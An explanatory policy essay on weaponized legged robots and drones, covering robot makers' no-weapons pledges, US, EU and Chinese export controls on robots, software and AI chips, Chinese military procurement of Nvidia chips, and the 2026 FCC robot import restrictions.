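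In February 2025 Google removed its entire list of applications it would not pursue. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The decision did not release Hassabis from the researchers' pledge of 2018, but that pledge is too narrow to replace the clause Google deleted.

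The staff had forced Google to adopt a policy but could not make it last. Google did not need approval from any customer, court or regulator to change it. A signatory could leave the robotics letter just as easily, because the letter has no end date and no procedure for withdrawal. It could also leave without a public announcement like Google's.

### Robot makers in 2026

Robert Playter was chief executive of Boston Dynamics when it signed the letter. Pearl (2026) reports in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* that Rohit Prasad, formerly of Amazon, took over in October 2026 as the company prepared to make humanoids in large numbers. The change in leadership does not indicate that the company will drop its weapons ban, but Prasad could remove the ban for future sales by editing the terms, which had already reached version 1.24 by December 2025.

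Pressure could also come from Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. In August 2026, Hyundai Motor Group signed an agreement with the South Korean army to study robots for logistics, transport, and guard and safety inspections, according to *현대차그룹·육군·산업부, 피지컬 AI 국방 도입 '맞손'* (함, 2026). The letter allows these support tasks.

In 2022 Hyundai Rotem, a sister company of Boston Dynamics, was developing a walking robot for counter-terrorism that would combine "unmanned weapon systems" with autonomy, and it described another of its military robots as "based on Spot" (Stop Killer Robots). The letter binds Boston Dynamics but not its sister companies. However, if Boston Dynamics licensed its software for an armed Rotem robot, it would be supporting others to weaponize that software. Checking for this would require seeing any agreement between the two companies. Rotem is also likely to bid in a tender,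 planned for early 2027, to supply robot dogs to the South Korean military (Edaily's *軍 '로봇개' 사업 본격화…현대로템·한화에어로, 또 무인체계 수주전* (2026)).

Agility may also have a military customer. *The global humanoid robot index*, from the news aggregator HumanoidMegaHub, lists a December 4 headline about Digit joining the Air Force. This is weak evidence, and an unarmed Digit in an Air Force warehouse would be within the rules.

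Unitree still describes its robots as civilian, although the Pentagon put it on a list of Chinese military companies in June.

Other companies, such as Ghost Robotics, never signed the pledge and want military work. Foundation, a humanoid maker in San Francisco, has a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop robot soldiers, according to *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026). Focal News, a small local outlet, reports in *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) that federal records and experts contradict Foundation's claims about its contracts and battlefield use. Demand seems to be growing, since the US Army held a competition in 2026 to explore military uses for humanoids (Terrill, 2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*).

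### What makes a promise credible

Suppose a company cares only about money. Let $G$ be the profit from secretly breaking its promise, $L$ the loss if customers find out, and $p$ the chance that they do. The company keeps its promise as long as

$$p\,L > G$$

If a company would earn $10 million by arming robots for an army and lose $50 million in civilian sales if caught, it will keep its promise only if it expects the chance of being caught to be more than one in five. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sincere-sounding letter does little without monitoring. When the chance of being caught is close to zero, even an enormous loss won't deter the company.

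Precise wording raises $p$, because outsiders can recognise a breach only if they know what counts as one. The signatories could define "support" and replace "when possible" with a fixed check, such as requiring a written statement of purpose for every order above a certain number of robots. They could also report each year how many sales they refused and how many licences they revoked. An independent auditor with access to serial numbers and service records could investigate a case like Unitree's, which outsiders currently can't settle.

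The size of $L$ depends on the company's customers. Boston Dynamics sells to factories and police departments that answer to workers and voters, so it would probably lose business if a Spot shot somebody. Unitree also has civilian customers to lose, but it still sold 18,000 quadrupeds the year after the armed robots appeared on Chinese television. Either buyers didn't blame the company or they cared more about the price.

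Monitoring doesn't stop a company from openly dropping its promise, as Google did. A company that announces a new policy has nothing to hide, and it probably loses less goodwill than one caught lying. To make withdrawal harder, a company has to give somebody else a right to object. It could promise in its contracts with civilian customers not to arm its robots, and to give refunds if it does, or it could commit to a year's public notice before any change. The 2022 letter has no provision of this kind.

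A law could also bind people who never signed a contract, including the second owner of a used robot. The companies asked policymakers for such rules in the letter, and Playter told Axios that "we need policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing it". But armies have the most reason to want armed robots, and a government that restricted everyone else would probably exempt its own army. Such a law might stop someone from mounting another paintball gun on a robot, but it would not have kept a rifle off a Unitree robot in a Chinese exercise.

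## How export law treats research, code and components

A robot maker can drop its promises, but it must obey export law, as must people who never promised anything, including professors. An American exporter who wilfully breaks that law can go to prison for up to 20 years. Export law controls some robots, far fewer designs and almost no published research, so the legged-robot work funded by the US Army could legally reach Hangzhou.

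### From a list to a licence

Export controls start with a list of products, most of them defined by technical thresholds. An exporter whose product meets a threshold checks whether exporting it to the destination country requires a licence. The exporter must also check who will receive the product and how they will use it, because some buyers and uses require a licence even for ordinary goods. Depending on the policy, officials then judge each application on its merits or apply a "presumption of denial", which in practice means they refuse nearly all of them.

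The American export rules for civilian drones, which changed on August 13, 2026, combine these tests. The law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that national security controls now begin at a flight time of three hours, up from 30 minutes. The maker of a hypothetical surveying drone that can fly for two hours and cover 100 kilometres can sell it to most countries without a licence. If the maker adds a high-grade thermal camera, the stricter controls return, because a buyer could otherwise get the camera by removing it from a cheap drone. If the drone's range reaches 300 kilometres, controls meant for missiles apply. Even the basic model needs a licence if the customer is the Chinese army.

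### Arms rules and dual-use rules

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. Exporters need a licence to send these items to nearly every country, with some exceptions for close allies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods and some less sensitive military ones.

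The EAR apply by default to anything, even office furniture, that the State Department or another agency doesn't control exclusively. Most products don't appear on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of sensitive items. These unlisted products are labelled EAR99 and usually need no licence unless they are going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted buyer, or are meant for a forbidden use.

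Modifying a product for a military customer can change its export category. Steptoe reports BIS guidance on drones that are not on the munitions list. Under that guidance, a company that adds even one minor feature only for a military buyer should check whether the drone now counts as a military aircraft.

Much of the American dual-use list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries founded in 1996. Its members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, then apply them through their own laws and make their own licensing decisions. The arrangement is not a treaty and cannot punish members. New entries need consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block them. China is not a member.

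The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 is law in every member state, though national authorities issue most of the licences. Its control list combines the Wassenaar list with the lists of other groups, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime. Exporters may also need a licence for unlisted goods that they know are for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

The EU regulation exempts technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work not primarily directed towards a practical aim. The American exemption also covers applied research. A European laboratory that trains a robot to climb stairs for rescue teams has a practical aim, so it would have to put the technology in the public domain by publishing it, or rely on the control list covering hardly any walking software.

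### Which entries reach robots and drones

These are the main American entries that matter for mobile robots:

| Technology | Entry | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian drones | EAR 9A012 | Flight beyond the operator's sight; strictest for long endurance, long range or sensitive sensors |
| Other long-range drones | EAR 9A120 | Certain complete drones that other entries miss |
| Less sensitive military drones | EAR 9A610 | Aircraft specially designed for military use but not on the munitions list |
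| Drone software and designs | EAR 9D001, 9D002, 9D004, 9E001 | Code and know-how for developing, making or operating listed drones |
| Drone swarms | ITAR Category VIII | Flight-control systems that let drones stay together or coordinate targeting |
| Military ground vehicles | ITAR Category VII | Includes uncrewed vehicles |
| Specialised robots | EAR 2B007 | Robots built for explosive munitions, high radiation or very high altitude |

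No control-list entry mentions legs. In a January 2025 rule, the State Department clarified that ground vehicles known as "robots" are subject to the same criteria as other vehicles, regardless of how they move or are controlled. A robot dog designed to carry a gun therefore gets no easier treatment than a tracked vehicle with the same gun. An ordinary laboratory quadruped without a weapon or a sensitive sensor is probably EAR99.

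Export control lists have no general entry for autonomy software. They mostly control software according to the machine it operates, so code written for a listed military drone can need a licence while the learning algorithm PPO does not. This makes sense, because nobody could enforce a control on PPO. But it also means a company can develop good software for an unlisted robot and sell it abroad without having to consider how easily a buyer could move it to an armed one.

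In November 2018 the US Commerce Department considered broader controls, asking for advice on restricting "emerging technologies". Its list of candidates included reinforcement learning, computer vision and swarming. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) reports that Stanford's head of export compliance warned that universities could deter top foreign students by accepting controlled work. Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, countered that China was exploiting gaps in American law.

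The department never imposed controls on those broad fields. It has instead selected narrower technologies under a legal test that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* summarises. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. All three factors would weigh against controlling reinforcement learning.

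Recent changes have mostly loosened controls on drones. In September 2025 the State Department reinterpreted the international missile-control rules to make drone sales easier, according to Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The same month, it removed from the munitions list some equipment that protects satellite navigation from jamming, reasoning that the equipment no longer gave a critical military advantage. It also added large underwater drones with certain military features to the list (Crowell & Moring's *Department of State Issues Final Rule Effective Sept. 15, 2025, Updating ITAR* (2025)). Another revision may follow, since PolicyRisk's *State Department Rewrites Munitions List, Including Underwater Drone Rules* lists a proposal open for comment until November 30, 2026.

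### What publication exempts

The EAR normally do not cover published technology or software. A researcher can also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author, a journal or the organisers of an open conference if the aim is to publish it (Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018)).

Some encryption software and one kind of design file stay under export control even after somebody posts them online. Under the 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the design file is one that is ready to go into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm. The government can therefore control a public file when it considers the file close enough to a weapon. It has no such rule for trained walking policies or for actuator designs like the MIT one that Chinese sellers copied.

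The second exemption is the fundamental research exclusion, which covers results that are not yet public. Without it, a professor might need a licence to discuss last week's experiment with a foreign student. Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts results that researchers intend to publish. It defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly", and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A paper that every journal rejects can still qualify, because the exclusion depends on the intention to publish (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*).

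The policy comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued on September 21, 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was exploiting open American science. Under its central rule, quoted in Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), classification is "the mechanism for control" when the government needs to control fundamental research it has funded at a university. Unless the research is classified or a statute provides otherwise, the government may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it.

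Military funding alone therefore doesn't end the exclusion. The Army could pay for work on robot legs and leave the researchers free to publish, and neither the Army nor the universities needed a licence to let people in China read the results. To keep the results from being published, the Army would have had to restrict publication in the contract or classify the work.

Researchers lose the exclusion when they accept certain conditions, such as the two named in Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, a sponsor's right to approve publication and limits on the research team's citizenship. A laboratory or company can also end it by deciding to keep a result secret. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information, a university briefly delays a paper to protect a patent, or a clause only reminds researchers of export law. If the restrictions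 later expire and the researchers become free to publish, the results qualify again.

The exclusion never covers equipment. A robot, motor or chip remains subject to export law even if its design is fully public. The exclusion also does not cover source code that a group intends to keep private, or confidential information that someone else supplies for the research, such as a manufacturer's unpublished motor designs.

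ITAR has a similar exclusion for universities. University research loses the exclusion if the US government funds the work and applies specific controls on access to the results, or if the researchers accept other restrictions on publication. The EAR exclusion also covers company laboratories, which matters in robotics because companies such as Amazon and Nvidia publish much of the research.

### Foreign students and a walking policy

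Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. Under the EAR, the export is deemed to be to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, while under ITAR it is deemed to be to every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. U.S. permanent residents are exempt. EU law has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule.

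In a hypothetical example, a robotics group at an American university buys a commercial four-legged robot and trains it to cross rubble. One member of the group is a doctoral student with Chinese citizenship.

1. **Training the policy.** The group intends to publish and has accepted no restrictions, so the student can see all the results without a licence. If the robot's manufacturer shares confidential source code to help, the exclusion doesn't cover that code. The group has to find out its classification before showing it to the student. For an ordinary robot the answer will probably be EAR99, with no licence needed.

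2. **Posting the paper and code.** Both are now published and outside the EAR. Anybody may download them, including a Chinese military university, and the group has no duty to check.

3. **Shipping the robot abroad.** The robot is equipment, so the group has to classify it, even if a member carries it in a suitcase. A partner in Zurich could probably receive it without a licence, provided it has no listed camera or navigation sensor. A Chinese university on the American trade blacklist, the Entity List, could need a licence even for an unlisted robot, and BIS would normally refuse it.

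4. **Signing a restricted defence contract.** The army wants the robot to follow soldiers and carry ammunition. It insists on approving publications and allows only US citizens on the project. New results from the contract lose the exclusion, and ITAR may apply if they relate directly to a military vehicle. In that case, sharing them with the student would count as an export to China, which the State Department would almost certainly refuse to license. If the work stays under the EAR and concerns an unlisted robot, export law alone might still let the student see it. The contract would not. The code from step 2 remains public.

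The blacklisted Chinese university can't easily get the robot in step 3, but it can download the software in step 2 and run it on a Unitree robot. The distinction makes some sense, because a physical robot can be sold to one customer and withheld from another, while a government can't keep a public paper from one country without keeping it from everybody, including the researchers who would have improved on it. But as a result, export law restricts the hardware, which is the part of a legged robot that China can most easily supply for itself.

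Pressure to narrow the exclusion has grown since 2021, largely through conditions on federal grants. Mayer Brown describes a bill introduced in September 2025 that would deny federal money for fundamental research with Chinese universities that support national defence. Congress dropped a more drastic proposal that would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report their later work with designated foreign organisations.

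Such rules would reduce what people learn by working together, such as which settings failed and how to keep a robot running, without stopping anyone from reading a paper. This practical knowledge can be more useful than the published method. The rules would mainly harm American laboratories that rely on foreign students, and students with no connection to an army.

### Limits on AI chips

Since published software is out of reach, the United States has concentrated on the hardware that runs it. In September 2022 it stopped exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the chips that laboratories then used to train large AI models. The main threshold in the later rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

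$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chip sales to China with case-by-case review. Chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so the H200 qualifies but the B200 doesn't. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must keep blacklisted users from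 accessing them remotely. Military buyers remain excluded.

BIS has since tightened the rules on Chinese companies outside China. In May it confirmed that their foreign subsidiaries still need licences (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A November 16 rule requires overseas data centres that rent computing power to companies from China, Russia and some other countries to identify the final users (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). It also requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get these licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

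Export controls on chips have very little effect on how robots learn to walk or drones learn to race, since one workstation or gaming card is enough for either. The RTX 4090, which was used to train Amazon's humanoid in 15 minutes, exceeds the total processing performance (TPP) threshold of 4,800 that the United States set in 2023. But Nvidia made a version for China with about 11 percent fewer processing cores. If training slowed in proportion, it would take about 17 minutes.

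The computers inside drones are even less powerful. Ukrainian investigators found Jetson Orin computers in Russian Molniya drones, and the fastest model in that range has a TPP of only about 1,100. Separate sanctions forbid their export to Russia, but Russian drone makers still obtained them.

Limits on chip exports could matter more for large models that recognise targets, plan missions or coordinate many machines. Training such a model can take weeks on hundreds or thousands of chips, which are harder to smuggle than a single chip.

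### Nvidia hardware in Chinese military research

Chinese patents and procurement records show that military institutions still use restricted chips. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* (2025) reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and tenders and found 35 patent applications from the previous two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100. All of them came from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology or the "Seven Sons", a group of sanctioned Chinese universities that do defence research. The same institutions filed 15 AI patents that cited Huawei's rival Ascend chips.

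The documents also show what the PLA wants to build. In November 2024 it issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, though Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone supplied them. Two dozen tenders and patents concerned drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. In June 2025 a PLA Rocket Force university filed a patent for a target-detection system trained on A100s.

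This evidence doesn't prove that the ban failed. The A100 went on sale in 2020, and the records don't give export dates, so some of the chips may have arrived legally. Nvidia told Reuters that small numbers of old, second-hand chips enabled nothing new. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the patents are consistent with its claim.

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, where Yang's team published its air-combat research in 2019, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 its management school bought two Nvidia H200 chips from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $133,000), according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The chips can't be left over from before the 2022 ban, because the H200 was announced more than a year after it.

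The university has also rented chips. In January its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune AI models and train with reinforcement learning. In April another of its institutes rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, which is useful for designing aircraft and for many other purposes. Nothing in the records links any of these contracts to a robot, a drone or the earlier dogfighting work. "Reinforcement learning" in a contract for fine-tuning could easily mean training a language model.

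Each server contract cost about 441,000 yuan, so the university rented eight H200s for seven months for about what it paid to buy one. If the servers ran day and night, the rent was around $1.60 per chip per hour. That price doesn't suggest a desperate shortage, and an institution that can rent has little need to pay a smuggler's markup. The purchase price of roughly $66,000 per chip looks high, since H200s commonly sold for $30,000 to $40,000 in the United States in 2025, but the record may include other equipment.

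Other evidence points to gaps in the controls. In November, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported on another blacklisted buyer. A Reuters review found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips (AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026)), although Nvidia maintains that the controls have effectively shut it out of China's data-centre market.

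There are signs that the controls still hurt. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters that they had affected its AI research "to some degree". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia's best chips because Chinese ones lagged behind. The commission also believes that export controls keep China's military behind (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). The PLA's demand is good evidence that Nvidia's chips are better, but weaker evidence that the controls have delayed any particular weapon. No public record shows that a lack of chips delayed a Chinese robot or drone.

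### When somebody else sells the same thing

A long-standing objection to export controls is that when a buyer can get an equivalent product from another country, a control takes sales from the exporting country's companies without denying the buyer anything. American law takes this foreign availability into account. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let companies export commercial drones with a flight time under one hour to most Wassenaar countries without a licence, citing their "broad foreign availability". The August rule went further for much the same reason.

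The objection is very strong for robot dogs. Unitree sells cheap quadrupeds in China, so a ban on sending Spot there would deprive the PLA of almost nothing. The objection is also strong for small drones, since China makes most of the world's supply. It is weaker for advanced chips, where the commission found that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, still trail Nvidia and AMD.

Defenders of controls reply that a substitute can be worse, dearer or later, and that any of these has military value. Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, interviewed Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Pentagon and thinks that advanced American chips could help China threaten US military superiority. A simple formula shows when the reply works. With a fixed budget $B$, a price per chip $c$, a speed per chip $s$ and an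 amount of computation $W$, training takes

$$T = \frac{W\,c}{B\,s}$$

An export control on chips can hinder work on one part of a robot and have no useful effect on another. If the control doubles the price of chips, or forces the buyer to use chips half as fast at the same price, training on the same budget takes twice as long. A walking policy would then take 40 minutes to train instead of 20, which is too short a delay to matter militarily. A large target-recognition model could take six months instead of three, and the team would get half as many attempts per year to fix its mistakes.

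Export controls cause less delay as Chinese substitutes improve, and the controls may speed up that improvement. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, examined several hundred PLA tenders from 2025 and found that more contractors claimed to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters couldn't confirm this, though it fits Beijing's campaign for domestic technology. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that continued sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips. Nvidia stood to earn billions from those sales, but the argument is sound if Chinese chips are about to catch up anyway. If they will stay behind for years, the sales would trade an American advantage for a dependence that the United States might never be able to use.

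The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff research paper, argues that even successful controls on training chips may not stop China from building AI advantages through its physical economy. Robots in factories and warehouses produce data, companies use the data to improve their models, and better models make it worth installing more robots. Chip controls do little to interrupt that cycle. The paper concerns industry and doesn't show that the PLA gets the data, but China already makes most of the world's robot dogs, which gives it a head start in learning where they fail.

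## Rules for legged robots in 2026

China's export-control list will have an entry for legged robots from December 29, 2026, while the American lists still have none. Under Announcement No. 63, which the Chinese commerce ministry and customs administration published on November 30, exporters will need a licence to sell certain robot dogs, joints, software and know-how abroad. Over the summer, the United States had limited which foreign robots companies can import and which the Pentagon can buy.

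### Which machines need a licence

The announcement has separate limits for robots that walk on feet and robots with wheels on their legs. A robot that meets any one of these limits requires a licence.

| Property | Robots with feet | Wheel-legged robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Total weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
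| Stable operation in heat or cold | At 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

English-language reports usually give the weight limit as 80 kilograms including the battery and leave out "at rated load". If officials count the payload, a 50-kilogram robot that can carry 30 kilograms is at the limit.

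The communications threshold is also ambiguous. The Chinese word, *diantai*, normally means a radio set or radio station. Officials probably mean something closer to a soldier's radio than to Wi-Fi, because if the word included Wi-Fi, nearly every robot on sale would need a licence and the other thresholds would be pointless.

One-legged and two-legged robots are exempt from the hardware rule unless they can combine to form a controlled machine. Some reports get this slightly wrong, including Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026), which explains that small humanoids such as Unitree's R1 are well under the weight limit. That is true, but the exemption depends on the number of legs, so a 90-kilogram humanoid would be exempt too.

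The Associated Press's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) attributes the exemption to humanoids' limited military potential. However, the Reuters review of procurement records found Chinese military institutions trying to acquire humanoids, which suggests they are less sure that this potential is limited.

Joints have their own rule, with two thresholds that both have to be met. A joint with maximum torque $\tau$ and mass $m$ needs a licence if

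$$\tau > 200 \text{ N·m} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\tau}{m} > 100 \text{ N·m/kg}$$

and if its designers made it specially for a controlled robot. Katz's Mini Cheetah actuator, at 17 newton metres, is nowhere near the first threshold. A humanoid's knee joint is outside the rule however strong it is, because the humanoid isn't a controlled robot. So the worry in some coverage about parts for Tesla's Optimus humanoid looks exaggerated, at least for joints designed specifically for it.

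### Four Unitree robots

Unitree's published specifications give a clear answer for two of these four robots.

| Robot | Relevant specifications | Does the machine need a licence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go2 | About 15 kg; up to 5 m/s (18 km/h) in the fastest version; climbs about 16 cm | Probably not, but see below |
| B2 | About 6 m/s (21.6 km/h); range above 20 km; jumps about 1.6 m | Yes, on speed, range and jumping |
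| AS2-W | Wheels on its legs | Only if it meets a wheel-legged limit |
| G1 | About 35 kg; two legs | No |

Any one of the B2's three figures would be enough to require a licence. Its strongest joints produce about 360 newton metres, so a spare joint shipped separately would need its own licence if it weighed less than 3.6 kilograms.

The Go2 is harder to classify. Unitree gives the research version a battery life of two to four hours. If it could walk for the full four hours, it would cover 16 kilometres at 4 kilometres per hour, which is over the limit, but only 12 at 3 kilometres per hour. The announcement doesn't specify a speed, load or type of ground for measuring range, so an exporter could conclude that the robot is either over or under the limit.

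A Go2's longest jump and highest climb also depend on its software. In *Robot Parkour Learning* (2023), Zhuang, Fu and colleagues trained Unitree's A1, an older robot of similar size, to climb a 40-centimetre obstacle and leap a 60-centimetre gap, both of which meet the new thresholds. The Go2 probably stays outside the rule if "maximum" means the most a robot can do with the maker's software, but Unitree's cheapest robot dogs could need licences if it means the most anybody has trained such a robot to do.

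When a robot comes close to a threshold, exporters have to declare it as uncontrolled and list its specifications. Customs officers can hold the shipment while they check. The announcement doesn't define "close", but a speed of 18 kilometres per hour would presumably qualify when the limit is 20.

Because it has wheels, a version of the AS2-W that reached 24 kilometres per hour, travelled 24 kilometres on one charge and climbed 79 centimetres would need no licence on those grounds. A robot with feet and the same abilities would exceed three limits. A satellite link, which a military buyer might well ask for, would make either robot subject to control.

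The thresholds mostly measure how well a robot moves and how long it lasts, not whether it can carry a weapon, which a fairly modest robot can do. The Go1 that US Marines fitted with a rocket launcher in 2023 is a little lighter than a Go2 and no faster, so a similar robot would probably need no licence.

### Wider rules for software and know-how

The exemption for humanoids applies only to complete machines. The software and technology lists cover legged robots of every type, including humanoids and small robot dogs.

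The software list has four entries:

- robot operating systems
- simulators
- platforms that divide a robot's computing between remote servers, nearby computers and the robot
- systems for collecting data and training models

The technology list has ten entries: the design of robot arms, dexterous hands, compliant joints, sensors that combine several senses, merging data from such sensors, motion and task control, task decision-making, interaction with people, navigation, and coordination of robot groups.

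A Chinese company can therefore sell a G1 to a laboratory in Boston without a hardware licence, but it may need a licence to explain how it designed the robot's hands. The sale may also require a software licence, because the G1 comes with an operating system specially designed for a legged machine, and that software is on the list. Officials presumably don't intend to exempt the robot and then control the software inside it, but the announcement contains no exemption for such software.

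The words "specially designed" exclude many general tools. Isaac Gym can simulate a factory arm as well as a robot dog, and ROS also runs on wheeled robots and drones. A version of such a tool adapted only for walking robots is more likely to count as specially designed.

China's research exemption is much narrower than the American one. It covers motion and task control for basic research, but none of the other nine technologies and no software. A university group in China could share its basic research on how a robot keeps its balance, but might need a licence to share the simulator it built for the same project.

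### Posting a simulator or a policy online

Booster Robotics, a Beijing company, can export its two-legged T1 robot under the humanoid exemption. But it has also posted *Booster Gym*, its code for training the robot to walk, online with a trained policy. The code looks very much like an item on the software list, a model-training system specially designed for a legged robot. Copies are already all over the world, so whether the list covers the code matters mainly for new versions that the company posts after December 29.

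A trained policy is harder to classify. The closest entry is motion control technology, since a policy isn't an operating system, a simulator or a training system. If officials accepted that classification, a policy from a university project on how robots balance could qualify for the basic-research exemption, but one that a company releases so that customers' robots can patrol a warehouse probably wouldn't. The announcement doesn't define basic research, and much of robotics falls between these two cases.

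Uploading a file may count as an export under Chinese law. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers sending controlled items, including technical data, out of the country. It also covers Chinese citizens and organisations providing them to foreigners, and a strict official could argue that a public upload does this. Unlike American law, Announcement No. 63 has no exemption for published software. Other Chinese rules may contain one, but until officials explain how they will treat public code, a cautious company lawyer might advise against posting it.

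I expect a lenient reading, mostly because a strict one would hurt Chinese robot makers. Laboratories rely on public code and simulator models to program Unitree's robots. If Unitree had to keep those private, its robots would be less useful to the researchers who buy them.

Even a strict reading of the rule would leave a lot of walking software available. It doesn't apply to a Swiss group that posts a policy it trained for a Unitree robot, unless the group used controlled Chinese technology. An army outside China could download that policy.

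### What the American measures restrict

The American measures of 2026 control purchases and imports. In June the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence law. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) explains that listing doesn't freeze a company's assets or block exports to it. For years, listing mainly affected a company's reputation.

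On June 30, 2026, the Pentagon lost the right to sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies. From June 30, 2027, it also can't buy their products through contractors or suppliers. The US Army can therefore no longer buy robot dogs directly from Unitree, and the second deadline should stop it from getting them through a reseller. Unitree could also lose civilian sales that the law still allows, because many companies avoid listed firms to be safe.

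The broadest measure came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. On July 28 the FCC (2026) stopped approving new foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" after a group of national security agencies judged them an unacceptable risk. The rule covers much more than humanoids, the only robots mentioned in the headline of Associated Press' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

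*FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026) defines advanced robotic devices as mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), work at a distance from their operator, and have sensors, a network connection and control software. This includes practically every robot dog. The definition excludes drones, surgical robots, artificial limbs and fixed industrial robots, among other devices.

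Four exemptions weaken the bar considerably:

- Models that the FCC had already approved can stay on sale.
- Owners can keep using robots they already have.
- The federal government can buy and use whatever it likes, as far as this rule is concerned.
- The Pentagon can give a manufacturer "conditional approval" for a new model.

Manufacturers can also import small batches of prototypes for testing. To get conditional approval, a company has to disclose its owners, the origin of every component and a dated plan for moving production to the United States. When Allen and colleagues wrote, no company had received conditional approval for a robot, though the Pentagon had granted 17 approvals in about three months for internet routers, which face a similar restriction.

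The rule applies to every foreign country, so the next model of Switzerland's ANYmal will need conditional approval, just as the next Unitree will. It can also affect American manufacturers, because a robot is exempt only if it is made in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65 percent of its total component cost. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that actuators account for at least half the cost of a quadruped's parts, so robot dogs built in Ohio with imported actuators would not qualify. Ghost Robotics, which gets its motors from South Korea, may have to do this calculation before it sells a new model to a city police force.

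### Where the GUARD Act stands

The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026) would give national security agencies a year to decide whether humanoids and quadrupeds from China and other "countries of concern" pose an unacceptable risk. If the agencies missed the deadline, the FCC would automatically have to bar all of these robots. The bill also covers robots from any company that has a technology-sharing or licensing agreement with a Chinese one, which could include some European and American firms. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, introduced the bill on June 3. The House has passed part of it, but it is not law.

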